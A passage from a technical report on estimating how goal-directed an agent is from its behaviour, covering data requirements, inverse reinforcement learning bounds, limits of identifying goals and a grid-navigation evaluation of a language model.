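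If the goal is unknown, the observer often has to estimate action probabilities state by state. Extra visits are then most useful in states that the system enters often and where those probabilities are still uncertain. If a mouse has made the same choice in all three visits to a junction, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the probability of that choice is 37%. At another junction, where it has made the same choice thirty times out of thirty, the limit is 90%, so the first junction needs more visits. A junction where the mouse has gone left in 500 of 1,000 visits needs few more, although its next move there is the hardest to predict.

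### Stopping when the score looks high

Deciding when to stop collecting data can also bias the result, even if every run is an ordinary one. A random mouse scores 0.053 on average after ten runs. If the observer checks the score after five runs, stops if the mouse has gone the same way relative to the cheese at least four times, and otherwise completes the ten runs, the average reported score rises to 0.123. This happens because the observer keeps early scores that are high by chance and adds more runs to low ones.

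The test for randomness has the same problem. If an observer repeats it after every run with the usual threshold of 1.92/n, and there is no limit on the number of runs, they will eventually reject randomness for any mouse that acts randomly.

Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids both problems. To detect a goal, the observer can instead check after every run and stop once the total gain reaches ln 20, or about 3 nats, as long as they fix the model policy before the first run. Ville's inequality extends the earlier argument from Markov's inequality to these repeated checks. For a random system, the probability that the runs ever become 20 times as likely under the policy as under random guessing is at most 1 in 20.

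With β = ln 2, the 80% mouse reaches this threshold after 16 to 18 runs on average. The guarantee still holds if the observer uses earlier runs to choose the next run's starting point or environment. It covers only the decision that the system isn't random. The score when the observer stops is still too high on average, so the observer should measure it on new runs.

### Sampled actions instead of exact probabilities

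Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses an open problem about choosing experiments to recover a system's model of its environment when the system's goal is known. The system's behaviour can reveal this model if an observer intervenes in the environment, tells the system about each intervention and watches how it responds.

For example, a doctor chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. The observer varies the probability α of that condition to find the value at which the doctor switches treatments. At that value, both treatments must seem equally good to the doctor, which gives an equation for their estimated effects. Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all problems of a certain kind, repeating this procedure recovers an approximate causal model from any system that, under every intervention, loses at most δ compared with the best policy.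 The model's error grows linearly with δ when δ is small.

Their procedure uses the system's exact action probabilities. Levine asks how many experiments the observer needs if each one returns only a single sampled action, and how that number depends on δ. He suggests starting with problems that have only two variables.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) avoids the sampling question by assuming a deterministic policy. It gives the agent a choice between two incompatible sequences of sub-goals and infers from the choice which is more likely to succeed. For an agent that can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals with a failure rate of δ relative to the best agent, the error in the estimate of a transition probability P is at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.075. Here n is the complexity of the goals,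 not the number of samples.

The treatment example shows why sampled actions make the problem harder. Suppose one treatment cures 80% of patients with the condition and 20% of those without it, and the other does the reverse. If the doctor always chooses the better treatment, the observer can find the switching point to within 0.01 by halving the range seven times, sampling one action each time.

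If the doctor is allowed to lose up to δ = 0.06 in the cure rate, they may mix the treatments in any proportion when α is between 0.45 and 0.55. Even at 0.4 or 0.6, they may choose the worse treatment half the time. The observer then needs repeated samples at each value of α to estimate the mixture, and can't find a precise switching point with any number of samples if the doctor's behaviour doesn't have one.

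## How the data requirement grows with the number of states

A 50-by-50 grid has 100 times as many states as a 5-by-5 grid. Depending on what an observer wants to estimate, the larger grid may require no more data, 100 times as much, or far more. As before, calculations without a named source are original to this report.

### Five targets on two grids

The last column of the table gives the factor by which the data requirement grows between these two grids if the horizon H, the number of actions (A = 4), the accuracy and the failure probability (δ = 0.05) stay the same.

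| Target | Dependence on S | One sample | Access | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a known goal | Only through β and the spread of returns | A trajectory | Ordinary runs, known dynamics | None if those stay the same |
| Score over d reward features | As above, if d is fixed | A trajectory | Ordinary runs, known dynamics | As above |
| Score over all state rewards | S − 1 | A trajectory | Ordinary runs, known dynamics | 104 |
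| Full policy | S ln S | One action in a chosen state | Generative model of the system | 156 |
| Feasible set | S² | One action and one next state | Generative model, unknown dynamics | 8,900 |

The 104-fold increase in required data comes from the overfitting bias, which is about (S − 1)/(2n) for S squares and n trajectories if every square can have its own reward. Keeping this bias at 0.05 nats takes 240 trajectories on the small grid and about 25,000 on the large one.

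Suppose the observer wants to estimate every action probability in the full policy to within 0.05, and the policy doesn't change from step to step. Hoeffding's inequality then gives about 1,660 calls per state on the small grid and 2,580 on the large one. The number per state rises because a larger grid has more states where an estimate could be off by more than 0.05 by chance. The totals are 41,000 and 6.4 million calls.

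The feasible-set figure comes from Metelli and colleagues' lower bound, which is proportional to S(ln(1/δ) + S). This product is 700 for the small grid and 6.3 million for the large one.

Most of the difference between 104 and 8,900 comes from having to learn the dynamics. If the observer already knows the dynamics and the policy is deterministic, one call per state and step reveals the feasible set, and the requirement grows only 100-fold. An observer who wants a score but doesn't know the dynamics may also face a requirement that grows like S².

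The bound also describes the hardest environments with S states, where an action can lead to almost any state. In a grid, a move leads only to a few nearby squares. An observer who knows this has far fewer probabilities to learn, so the data requirement again grows close to 100-fold.

With a fixed horizon, the system may not reach the additional squares. Only 91 squares of the large grid lie within 12 moves of a corner. If every run starts in that corner and H = 12, the number of free rewards rises from 24 to 90 and the bias grows less than fourfold. The bias grows by the factor of 104 only if runs start all over the grid.

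### When runs get longer too

Crossing from corner to corner takes 8 moves on the small grid and 98 on the large one. If H grows in the same proportion, the H³ term in the feasible-set bound grows by a factor of about 1,840, and the whole bound grows 16 million-fold. For a grid of side L, the bound then grows like L⁷.

The bias from searching over state rewards still grows 104-fold if each square has the same reward at every step. If the reward may also depend on the step, there are up to H(S − 1) free rewards, and the bias grows about 1,300-fold.

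For a known goal, the effect of longer runs depends on how the observer defines accuracy. Suppose a mouse passes H junctions, and at each one it independently has an 80% chance of turning the correct way. It gets +1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. The variances of the turns add up, so estimating the score to within 0.05 nats takes 473H runs, or about 3,800 for 8 junctions and 46,000 for 98.

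However, the score also grows with H. If the observer accepts an error of 5% of the maximum score, H ln 2, then 123 runs are enough for 8 junctions and 10 runs are enough for 98, because a run with more junctions contains more choices. This advantage disappears if an early mistake spoils the rest of the run, since mistakes then no longer average out within a run.

### Seeing every state at least once

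An observer who can only watch ordinary runs has to wait for the system to visit a state. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that only states the system reaches with positive probability affect the feasible set. This holds for optimal systems, soft-optimal systems, and those that sample actions from a softmax of the optimal action values.

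Let p be the smallest probability that a run visits such a state. The chance that n independent runs all miss a particular state is at most (1 − p)^n, so the chance that they miss any of S states is at most S(1 − p)^n. Keeping this below δ takes about

ln(S/δ)/p

runs. The logarithm only rises from 6.2 to 10.8 between the two grids, but p can fall a lot. A run of 12 steps visits at most 12 squares. If all squares are equally likely, p is therefore at most 0.48 on the small grid and 0.0048 on the large one. The exact version of the formula then gives 10 runs and about 2,250 runs.

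Measuring systems that prefer certain routes takes even more runs. If a system reaches a square only after three mistakes that each have probability 0.1, then p is 0.001, and the large grid takes about 10,800 runs.

A score for a known goal doesn't need such complete coverage. With returns between −1 and 1, missing all the runs through this square changes the average return by at most about 0.002. At β = ln 2, a change of 0.002 in the average return changes the score by about 0.0014 nats.

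### Recordings that nobody can extend

Sometimes the observer has a fixed set of recordings and no access to the system or the environment. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies this case with two sets of trajectories, one from an optimal expert and one from another policy that may explore more. If neither policy ever tries some action in some state, the observer can't learn where that action leads, even from unlimited recordings. The feasible set depends on where actions lead, so the observer can't learn that set exactly.

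Lazzati and colleagues therefore define an inner set and an outer set of rewards. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every environment consistent with unlimited recordings of this kind. The outer set contains those that make the expert optimal under at least one such environment. The feasible set lies between the two, and they prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from these data.

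Suppose a mouse always takes the left tunnel, which leads to chamber 1, and nobody has recorded where the right tunnel leads. There are k chambers, and the reward depends only on which one the mouse enters. The outer set contains every reward, because the right tunnel might lead to the worst chamber. The inner set contains only rewards for which chamber 1 is the best. If a reward is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all chambers alike, it is in the inner set with probability 1/k.

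If the right tunnel leads to chamber 2, half of all rewards are feasible. With three chambers, the observer knows only that this share is between 1/3 and 1. With 50 chambers, the lower limit falls to 1/50. So a larger environment can widen this range even when it gives the mouse no new choices, and more recordings of the same kind don't narrow it.

The amount of data needed to estimate the inner and outer sets depends on the states in the recordings and not on all S states. If the expert provides all the data, the upper bound on the number of trajectories, ignoring logarithms of the other quantities, is of the order of

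H³N ln(1/δ) (ln(1/δ) + M)/ε² + ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ρ))

N is the number of combinations of state and step that the expert reaches, M is the largest number of states it reaches at any one step, and ρ is the smallest probability of any state and action in its runs. The last term is the amount of data needed for coverage, so it doesn't depend on the accuracy ε.

An expert that always takes the same route in an environment without wind can reach only one state at each step, so N is H and M is 1 on both the large and small grids. The bound is low here because there is little to learn from such recordings. The inner and outer sets may still be very far apart.

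With finite data, the estimated inner set can also contain rewards that aren't feasible. A second algorithm by Lazzati and colleagues considers every statistically plausible environment so that, with high probability, every reward in its inner set makes the expert exactly optimal. This guarantee requires more data. But a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others is always in the true inner set, so finding a reward in that set isn't evidence that the expert has a goal.

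Requiring coverage of every state is often too strict. Work on offline reinforcement learning often uses a *concentrability coefficient* instead. This is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the policy of interest takes an action in a state to how often the recordings show that action there. If the policy takes an action in a particular state in 20% of runs, and 1% of the recordings show it, the coefficient is at least 20. To see that choice equally often, the observer needs roughly 20 times as many recordings as if they came from the policy itself, however many other states there are.

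According to Lazzati and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues use recordings with partial coverage to obtain rewards that make the expert nearly optimal. The guarantee holds only if the policy that produced the recordings is sufficiently close to the expert's.

For MEG, the policy of interest is the best-fitting soft-optimal policy. If the system is soft-optimal, its own policy is the best-fitting one and the coefficient is 1. But an observer who doesn't know the dynamics can't always check whether the system is soft-optimal. In the earlier example of a mouse with an unseen shortcut to the cheese, the best-fitting policy makes the "wrong" first move half the time, but the mouse never makes it, so the coefficient is infinite.

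### A lower bound of order S log S

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who knows the optimal policy but must learn the transition probabilities from a single trajectory. The observer wants to find a reward that makes this policy optimal in the true environment. In the paper's hardest cases, finding one takes at least on the order of S log S recorded transitions, where S is the number of states.

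The construction has two actions and rewards that depend only on the state. The optimal action is the same everywhere and leads to all S states with equal probability, while the other action has slightly different probabilities. The environment has S versions, each with a reward that makes the right action optimal in that version but in none of the others.

The observer needs about (ln S)/2 nats of information to pick the correct version half the time, and one transition provides at most about 3.4/S nats. For 2,500 states, the bound implies that any method fails at least half the time with up to about 2,350 transitions, which is less than one per state.

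The growth with S comes partly from the way the problems change. Komanduru and Honorio require the optimal action to be better than the other one by some margin κ in every state, on a scale where the absolute rewards add up to 1. In their construction, κ shrinks like S^(−3/2) and is about 0.000006 for 2,500 states. In a second version of the bound they leave κ free, and the number of transitions is then of order

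ln S/(S²κ²)

For a fixed κ, this falls as S grows, until κ is too large for the construction. The difficulty therefore comes from having to distinguish two almost equivalent actions, and having many states is not enough to cause it. In one of the paper's simulations, with only 7 states and κ of about 0.0032, the second bound is about 370 transitions, or 53 per state.

All the IRL methods Komanduru and Honorio tested there had a success rate below 50% when the number of samples was below or close to the bound. They found the same with 5 states. These problems are too small to test how the requirement grows with S. The bound also doesn't apply to a goal-directedness score, because they measure success by whether the estimated reward produces the right policy.

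### What structure in the environment buys

Large environments usually have some structure that lets an observer generalise from one state to another. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, study *linear MDPs*, a simple model of such structure. Every combination of state and action has d known features. The reward and the probability of each next state are each a weighted sum of these features, with weights the observer doesn't know. Learning about the weights in one part of the environment helps the observer everywhere else.

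Lazzati and colleagues prove that, even with this structure, estimating the feasible set takes on the order of S observations of the expert. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the observer can choose which states to observe, because the features restrict the environment and the reward but not the policy. In the earlier example with 1,000 states, the observer has to check every state to rule out a single odd choice.

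If the observer already knows the policy, the requirement falls to on the order of

H⁵d(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²

exploratory runs, ignoring logarithms, and S no longer appears. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues extend the negative result to sub-optimal experts and to some other kinds of structure.

Their remedy is to ask how well a reward fits instead of whether it fits. They define the *noncompatibility* of a reward r as the return that the expert gives up under it:

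C(r) = J*(r) − J(r)

J*(r) is the highest expected return any policy can achieve, and J(r) is the expert's expected return. The feasible set contains the rewards with C(r) = 0. For the muffin eater, a reward that gives the cake 0.01 more than the muffin has a noncompatibility of 0.01, while one that gives the muffin −1 and the soup +1 has a noncompatibility of 2. The feasible set excludes both rewards, regardless of how large their noncompatibility is.

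Lazzati and colleagues estimate J(r) from the expert's recordings and J*(r) from separate exploration. In a linear MDP, their method can estimate C(r) to within ε for all the rewards at once using on the order of H³d ln(1/δ)/ε² expert trajectories, plus the number of exploratory runs given by the formula above. The number of expert trajectories doesn't depend on S because the expert's return under every such reward is determined by its average features at each step, and one unusual state in a thousand hardly changes these averages.

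Without linear structure, the exploration takes on the order of H³SA(S + ln(1/δ))/ε² runs to cover all rewards. From the small grid to the large one, this grows 8,900-fold, as does the feasible-set bound. For a single reward, S + ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1/δ), and the number of runs grows 100-fold. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can use fewer runs in the hardest cases, apart from logarithmic factors. So noncompatibility doesn't reduce the data needed to learn an unstructured environment, but an observer who estimates it can benefit from structure, unlike one who estimates the feasible set.

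For a single goal in a known environment, Hoeffding's inequality gives 2H² ln(2/δ)/ε² expert trajectories if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

### Could compatibility serve as a score?

For a known goal, noncompatibility needs only a change of scale:

score = 1 − C(r)/(J*(r) − J(random))

This is Everitt and colleagues' GD score, except that it uses the best possible return instead of the best return a system of the same ability could get.

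Small errors in the reward have less effect on this score than on MEG. When the observer wrongly assigns the cake a reward 0.01 higher than the muffin's, the muffin eater's score falls only from 1 to 0.97, while its MEG falls by about two thirds.

However, the score depends only slightly on how hard the task is. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.6 with two tunnels and 0.78 with ten, but its MEG is seven times as high with ten tunnels as with two.

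When the goal is unknown, every policy is perfectly compatible with a constant reward. The score excludes constant rewards because they make both C(r) and the denominator zero, but it is unreliable for rewards that are almost constant. If the best policy earns 0.01 more than a random one, an error of 0.01 in C(r) changes the score by 1.

The observer could consider only rewards for which this gap is at least g. To get the score to within ε, they would then have to estimate C(r) to within about gε, which takes 1/g² times as much data, or 100 times as much for g = 0.1. In a linear MDP, the amount of data needed would still not depend on S. The observer would also have to exclude rewards for the system's own actions, as with MEG.

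### A language model on larger and larger grids

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses the same number of trajectories for each grid size. It tests GPT-OSS-20B on grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 squares and six wall densities, from open grids to mazes, with ten random grids for each combination. The model made ten attempts on each grid. Each attempt could take at most 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path.

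The share of optimal moves fell with each increase in grid size, most sharply from 95.2% at a side length of 9 to 84.1% at 11. The other two measures compare action frequencies in each square. One is the entropy of the model's policy, and the other is its *Jensen–Shannon divergence* from an optimal policy, which is 0 if the two policies are identical and ln 2 (0.69 nats) if they share no actions. Both rose with grid size and wall density.

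The researchers used move frequencies because the model's own probabilities are uninformative here. By the time the model has finished reasoning, it has already chosen a move and gives it a probability close to 1. But measuring frequencies requires repeated visits to the same square.

The share of optimal moves doesn't have this problem, because it is an average over trajectories and doesn't require estimating the policy in each square. The entropy and the divergence both have it. As before, chance differences between the action frequencies lower the estimated entropy, but they raise the estimated divergence on average, because the divergence is a convex function of the action probabilities.

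The table gives the expected estimates in a single square for two simple agents. One chooses at random between two equally good moves. The other takes the only optimal move 80% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake.

| Visits to the square | Random choice: entropy | Random choice: divergence | 80% optimal: entropy | 80% optimal: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.216 | 0 | 0.139 |
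| 3 | 0.477 | 0.065 | 0.306 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.014 | 0.443 | 0.078 |
| True value | 0.693 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.075 |

After one visit, the estimated entropy is zero whatever the agent does. The agent that chooses between two equally good moves matches the optimal policy exactly, because the paper defines that policy as choosing randomly among the best moves. But its estimated divergence after one visit is 0.216.

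These errors probably grow with the size of the grid. If the outer ring of squares is wall, an open grid of side 7 has 25 free squares and one of side 15 has 169. Ten shortest-path runs between opposite corners take 80 moves on the small grid and 240 on the large one. If the runs spread out evenly, they visit each square an average of 3.2 times on the small grid and 1.4 times on the large one. Matching the small grid's 3.2 visits per square would take 23 runs on the large grid.

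A model that behaved the same way on all grids would therefore seem to have lower entropy and higher divergence on larger ones. Reported entropy rises despite this bias, so the true rise may well be larger. Part of the rise in divergence may come from having fewer visits per square, but the drop in the share of optimal moves suggests that part of it is real.

The measures average over all the squares that the model visited at least once and give each the same weight, so a dead end that it entered in one run out of ten counts as much as the starting square. More runs would add more of these rarely visited squares. The average would then change both because it covers different squares and because the estimates in each square improve.

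The divergence also penalises a model for favouring one of several equally good moves. If the model always picks the same one of two such moves, the true divergence in that square is 0.216, although every move it makes there is optimal. On open grids, where such ties are common, the model made only optimal moves, so any true divergence there comes from favouring some optimal moves over others.

Comparisons between grids of the same size are safer. The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids for each change, they found no significant difference in any measure. These changes preserve grid size, wall density and shortest path length, so the errors from rarely visited states should be about the same in both grids and largely cancel.

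Tests that count whole runs also avoid the problem. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Another test had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with reaching it in 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

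Measuring MEG for the known goal of reaching the target square would also avoid estimating the policy square by square. For a roughly soft-optimal model that makes some mistakes, the bias from fitting β would be about the same on a grid of side 15 as on one of side 7. But searching over rewards for all 169 free squares of the larger grid would mean fitting up to 168 reward differences to ten runs, which is far too few for the bias formula to apply.

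## What more trajectories cannot settle

Suppose a maze has four tunnels and the cheese is always in the second. One simulated mouse looks at a map, finds the cheese and plans a route to it. Another has a lookup table with a single entry, "take the second tunnel". Their recordings are identical, so both have an estimated MEG for getting the cheese of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, after any number of runs.

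Suppose the experimenter now puts the cheese in a random tunnel before each run and marks its location on the map. The planner still gets the cheese every time and scores 1.39. The mouse with the table gets it in a quarter of the runs, as often as a mouse that moves at random, and scores 0.

*Sampling error* is the difference between an estimate from n trajectories and the value it approaches as n grows. *Identification error* is the difference between that value and the quantity the observer wants to know. If the observer wants the score in the original maze, the identification error is zero, because 1.39 nats is correct for both mice. If they want to know how the mouse with the table would score when the cheese moves, the error is 1.39 nats, and more runs in the original maze won't reduce it. The confidence intervals so far cover only sampling error. As before, calculations without a named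 source are original to this report.

### Which outcomes the observer records

Suppose one of the four tunnels leads to cheese, one to bread and one to seeds, the fourth is empty, and the mouse always goes to the cheese. If the observer records only whether the mouse found food, the best model mouse picks one of the three food tunnels at random, and the score is ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats. If the observer records which food the mouse found, the score is ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

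The score can miss a goal that nobody thinks to record. If a mouse always goes to the warmer side of its cage, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, its MEG for getting the cheese is 0. MacDermott and colleagues point out that for systems that follow instructions, the target variables have to include the instruction. If a mouse goes wherever a lamp points, and the lamp points each way half the time, the mouse scores 0 when the observer records only where it ends up and 0.69 when the lamp's direction is included.

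The opposite mistake is to include the system's own actions, which gives the mouse that always goes left the maximum score.

MacDermott and colleagues reply that MEG measures the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of goal-directedness. Their theorem on intermediate variables also offers some protection, because an observer who records everything about tomorrow's state that the system can affect won't miss a goal for next week.

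This protection requires more trajectories, because a reward over more variables has more weights to fit. It can also readmit the trivial goals. In a grid without wind, the mouse's next square shows its last move, so a reward for being on the left amounts to a reward for going left. The observer has to decide whether that counts as a goal, because more data can't settle it.

### Goals and mistakes

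Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the observer knows the system's complete policy, so their result does not depend on sampling. They explain the policy by a reward function and a *planner* (a rule that turns any reward function into a policy), both unknown to the observer.

If we assume nothing about the planner, any reward function can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. A mouse that always goes to the cheese might want it and plan well, want nothing and act from habit, or hate cheese and always do the opposite of what it wants.

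Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. A short program can turn any explanation of the policy into one that treats it as a habit, by running the planner on the reward function and keeping the resulting policy. The habit explanation is therefore never much longer than the original. Another short program reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given, so "wants cheese" and "hates cheese but always errs" are about equally simple.

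They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the habit explanation, because the reasonable explanations have to specify every bias. In one experiment, for example, an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Watching the system in more environments doesn't necessarily help. A mouse that hates cheese and always acts against its own interests goes to the cheese in every maze. (Amin and Singh's experiments with many environments avoid this problem by assuming that the agent is optimal.)

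Yet people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about plausible goals and reasonable behaviour that they could not have learned from observation alone. MEG contains such an assumption because it compares every system with soft-optimal policies. It also avoids part of the problem by allowing β to be negative. The mouse that wants the cheese and the one that hates it but always errs get the same score, so the observer needn't know which one they are watching, but a mouse that acts purely from habit also gets that score.

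The assumption about mistakes can change the score a lot. In CliffWorld, the agent that took random actions in a tenth of its steps got only 6% of the optimal agent's score. An observer could instead assume, as Orseau and colleagues do, that all mistakes are equally likely, however bad they are. If every square has one best move, this model predicts the agent's moves 1.04 nats per step better than guessing, compared with 1.39 for an agent that never errs, so the score would be 75% of the maximum. Both scores use the agent's exact policy, so more data would not bring them closer together.

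Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that an observer who assumes even a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can infer a reward very far from the true one. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. They call a model ε-robust to a particular misspecification if, among other conditions, the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one.

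Omitting a factor from the observer's model can affect the inferred reward much more than the MEG score. Suppose a mouse slightly prefers cheese and would go towards it 51% of the time, but a draught that the observer's model omits reduces this to 49%. The observer concludes that the mouse prefers to avoid cheese. The inferred reward is then at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one, but MEG is 0.0002 nats with or without the draught.

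The sign of the score is less reliable. Skalse and Abate also consider errors in parameters such as the discount rate, which determines how much less a later reward counts. Suppose a mouse values cheese at two crumbs, but each step of waiting reduces a reward's value by 20%. If the mouse can have one crumb now or cheese four steps later, it takes the crumb, because the cheese is worth only 2 × 0.8^4, or 0.82 crumbs. If it always does this, an observer who ignores discounting gives it a signed score of −0.69 instead of +0.69.

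*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to reduce such errors: adding detail to the model by hand and learning the model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits the second approach, because behaviour alone can't separate the model from the reward. They mention a method that starts with a noisily rational planner, which supplies the missing assumption, and adapts it to the system's systematic mistakes.

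### Behaviour in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer from recordings of an AI system in one environment about its choices in another. They assume that the system chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's actions in the recorded environment, which they call *grounding*. The observer sees the utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and has data on every action in all circumstances.

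In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. A blood-pressure marker is positive in 40% of patients. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half. What will the AI choose if every patient also takes a drug that makes the marker positive?

Nothing changes for the 40% who already had a positive marker. They contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the difference between the overall success rates of A and B. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once the drug has changed their marker. A might work for all of them and B for none, or the reverse. The AI may therefore believe that A's success rate is anywhere from 0.4 lower than B's to 0.8 higher.

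Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the recorded data equally well but differ on how well treatments A and B work for patients taking a new drug. In the first, A works for 80% of these patients and B for 20%, so an AI with this model chooses A. In the second, A works for 40% and B for 80%, so the AI chooses B. Suppose the first model is true and two AIs differ only in which model they have. Before the new drug, both could have chosen the better treatment, each with an MEG of 0.69 for curing patients. With the new drug, the AI with the first model would have a signed score of +0.69, and the other would have −0.69.

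More recordings don't narrow this range, because its width is twice the share of patients whose marker the drug changes. If the marker had been positive in 80% of patients, with the same success rates among them, A's advantage would lie between 0.2 and 0.6, and the observer could rule out B.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's predicted probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation, A's advantage lies between about −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI might pursue a substitute for health that is present in at least 90% of healthy patients, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the AI knows that the new environment affects the marker but not how, the recordings don't exclude any choice.

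Behaviour still carries some information about new environments. Without any data, the range would be −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues also prove that the bounds tighten if the AI is grounded in several environments. A trial in which some patients take the new drug would show which treatment the AI chooses for them, but not what it would do if they took a third drug.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest interventions for a similar reason. A goal that keeps predicting behaviour when the environment changes is more likely to be the true one than a goal that predicts it only in the original environment. They leave the interventions to future work.

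### Unknown dynamics

Recordings alone can't determine MEG, as MacDermott and colleagues say, because recordings don't show where untried moves lead. The mouse with an unseen shortcut is an example.

Recordings can also mislead an observer about the moves the system does make. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese, which is on the left in half of the runs and on the right in the others, but the observer doesn't record where the cheese is. In the recordings, going left always leads to cheese, and so does going right. An observer who learns the dynamics from these recordings would conclude that every move leads to cheese, which implies an MEG of 0 instead of the correct 0.69.

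The observer can avoid this error by running a random policy in the same cage and seeing that it finds the cheese only half the time. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithms require this kind of access to the environment but no explicit causal model, so they work even when there are hidden common causes, such as the position of the cheese here.

The observer may also be wrong about which actions are possible. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors can be catastrophic for inferring rewards. If the right-hand exit is locked, a mouse that goes left to the cheese has no choice and scores 0, but an observer who doesn't know about the lock gives it 0.69.

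Errors of this kind are often the easiest to remove. A researcher who tests a program in a simulated grid can read the dynamics from the code, but one who studies a wild animal or a system already in use may not be able to experiment at all.

### Can a score be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

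Rajcic and Søgaard begin with cases in which a behavioural definition can't distinguish the lack of a goal from the lack of means to pursue it, such as a stone that craves cheese but can't move, or a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 in both cases if the reward depends only on the outcome. They object that 0 is also the highest score anything could get there, so the stone is as goal-directed as it could be. But this is a problem only if one takes 0 to mean that there is no goal, rather than no evidence of one. They themselves regard such cases as technical problems that would be easy to address.

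A more serious difficulty is that goals can always be more specific. If the only cheese in the grid is mozzarella, a mouse that wants cheese behaves just like one that wants mozzarella. Adding cheddar would distinguish these two goals, but the mouse might also want one particular piece, or want to eat it now rather than later. An observer can distinguish any two goals that would produce different behaviour in some feasible experiment, but can't test every possible refinement.

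Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG assumes a single agent. If two mice watch each other and move at the same time, the causal graph contains a cycle, and the known methods for finding their strategies take time that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This makes a score slow to compute but not subjective. If one mouse follows a fixed policy, the observer can treat it as part of the other's environment.

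They also do not expect the system's internals to settle the matter. Different mechanisms can make a mouse pursue cheese, and the mouse may be looking for cheese while representing only "something yellow". They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that the task is hard to read from raw weights, but running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably reveal it.

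The central premise comes from Dennett's view that attributing a goal is justified when it helps predict behaviour. Several attributions may therefore be justified at once, and a goal-directedness score describes how well a framework fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

A MEG score depends on the observer's choices, but it isn't arbitrary. Once observers agree on the environment, the variables, the class of goals and the model of mistakes, the score has one true value, and an estimate of it has a definite error. The mouse in the cheese tunnel scores 0.29 for finding food and 1.39 for finding a particular food, and both numbers are correct. Speed is relative in the same way, since a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the track.

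Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers use them in suitable settings and state their assumptions. Their objection still applies to anyone who calls a system highly goal-directed without specifying the goal.

### What other data can add

Three other kinds of data reduce different errors:

| Source of error | Varied environments | Interventions or a simulator | Access to internals |
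|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of variables | Separate goals that coincide in one environment | Show which outcomes the system can affect | May suggest variables to record |
| Model of mistakes | Show which mistakes recur | Can test abilities separately | May separate planning from habit |
| New environments | Narrow the range of possible behaviour | Settle the cases tested | May reveal the system's world model |
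| Unknown dynamics | Help if the system tries new actions | Can remove the error | Show only what the system represents |

No data can determine what should count as a goal, or whether to describe a preference as seeking something or avoiding its opposite. Even an observer who read a program's source code could equally well describe a search that maximises a stored reward as one that minimises its negative.

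A system's internals could be most useful for predicting its behaviour in new environments, because Bellot and colleagues' bounds are wide only while the system's world model is unknown. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to recover such a model from GPT-OSS-20B. On 11×11 grids, a small neural network correctly identified 75.7% of the cells from the language model's activations, compared with 39.1% for a linear classifier. Even on the largest grids, the average error in locating the agent and the goal was less than two cells.

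The reconstructed grids accounted for many of the language model's mistakes, but overall they did not predict its moves better than the real grids did. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid and 86.9% on the real one. The researchers got higher agreement by allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but each extra candidate also makes more moves count as optimal.

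Researchers also looked for evidence of planning by using a decoder to predict the model's next five moves from activations recorded before it began its written reasoning. The decoder got all five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because paths through a grid often continue in the same direction. A system that follows a lookup table instead of planning could also have predictable moves.

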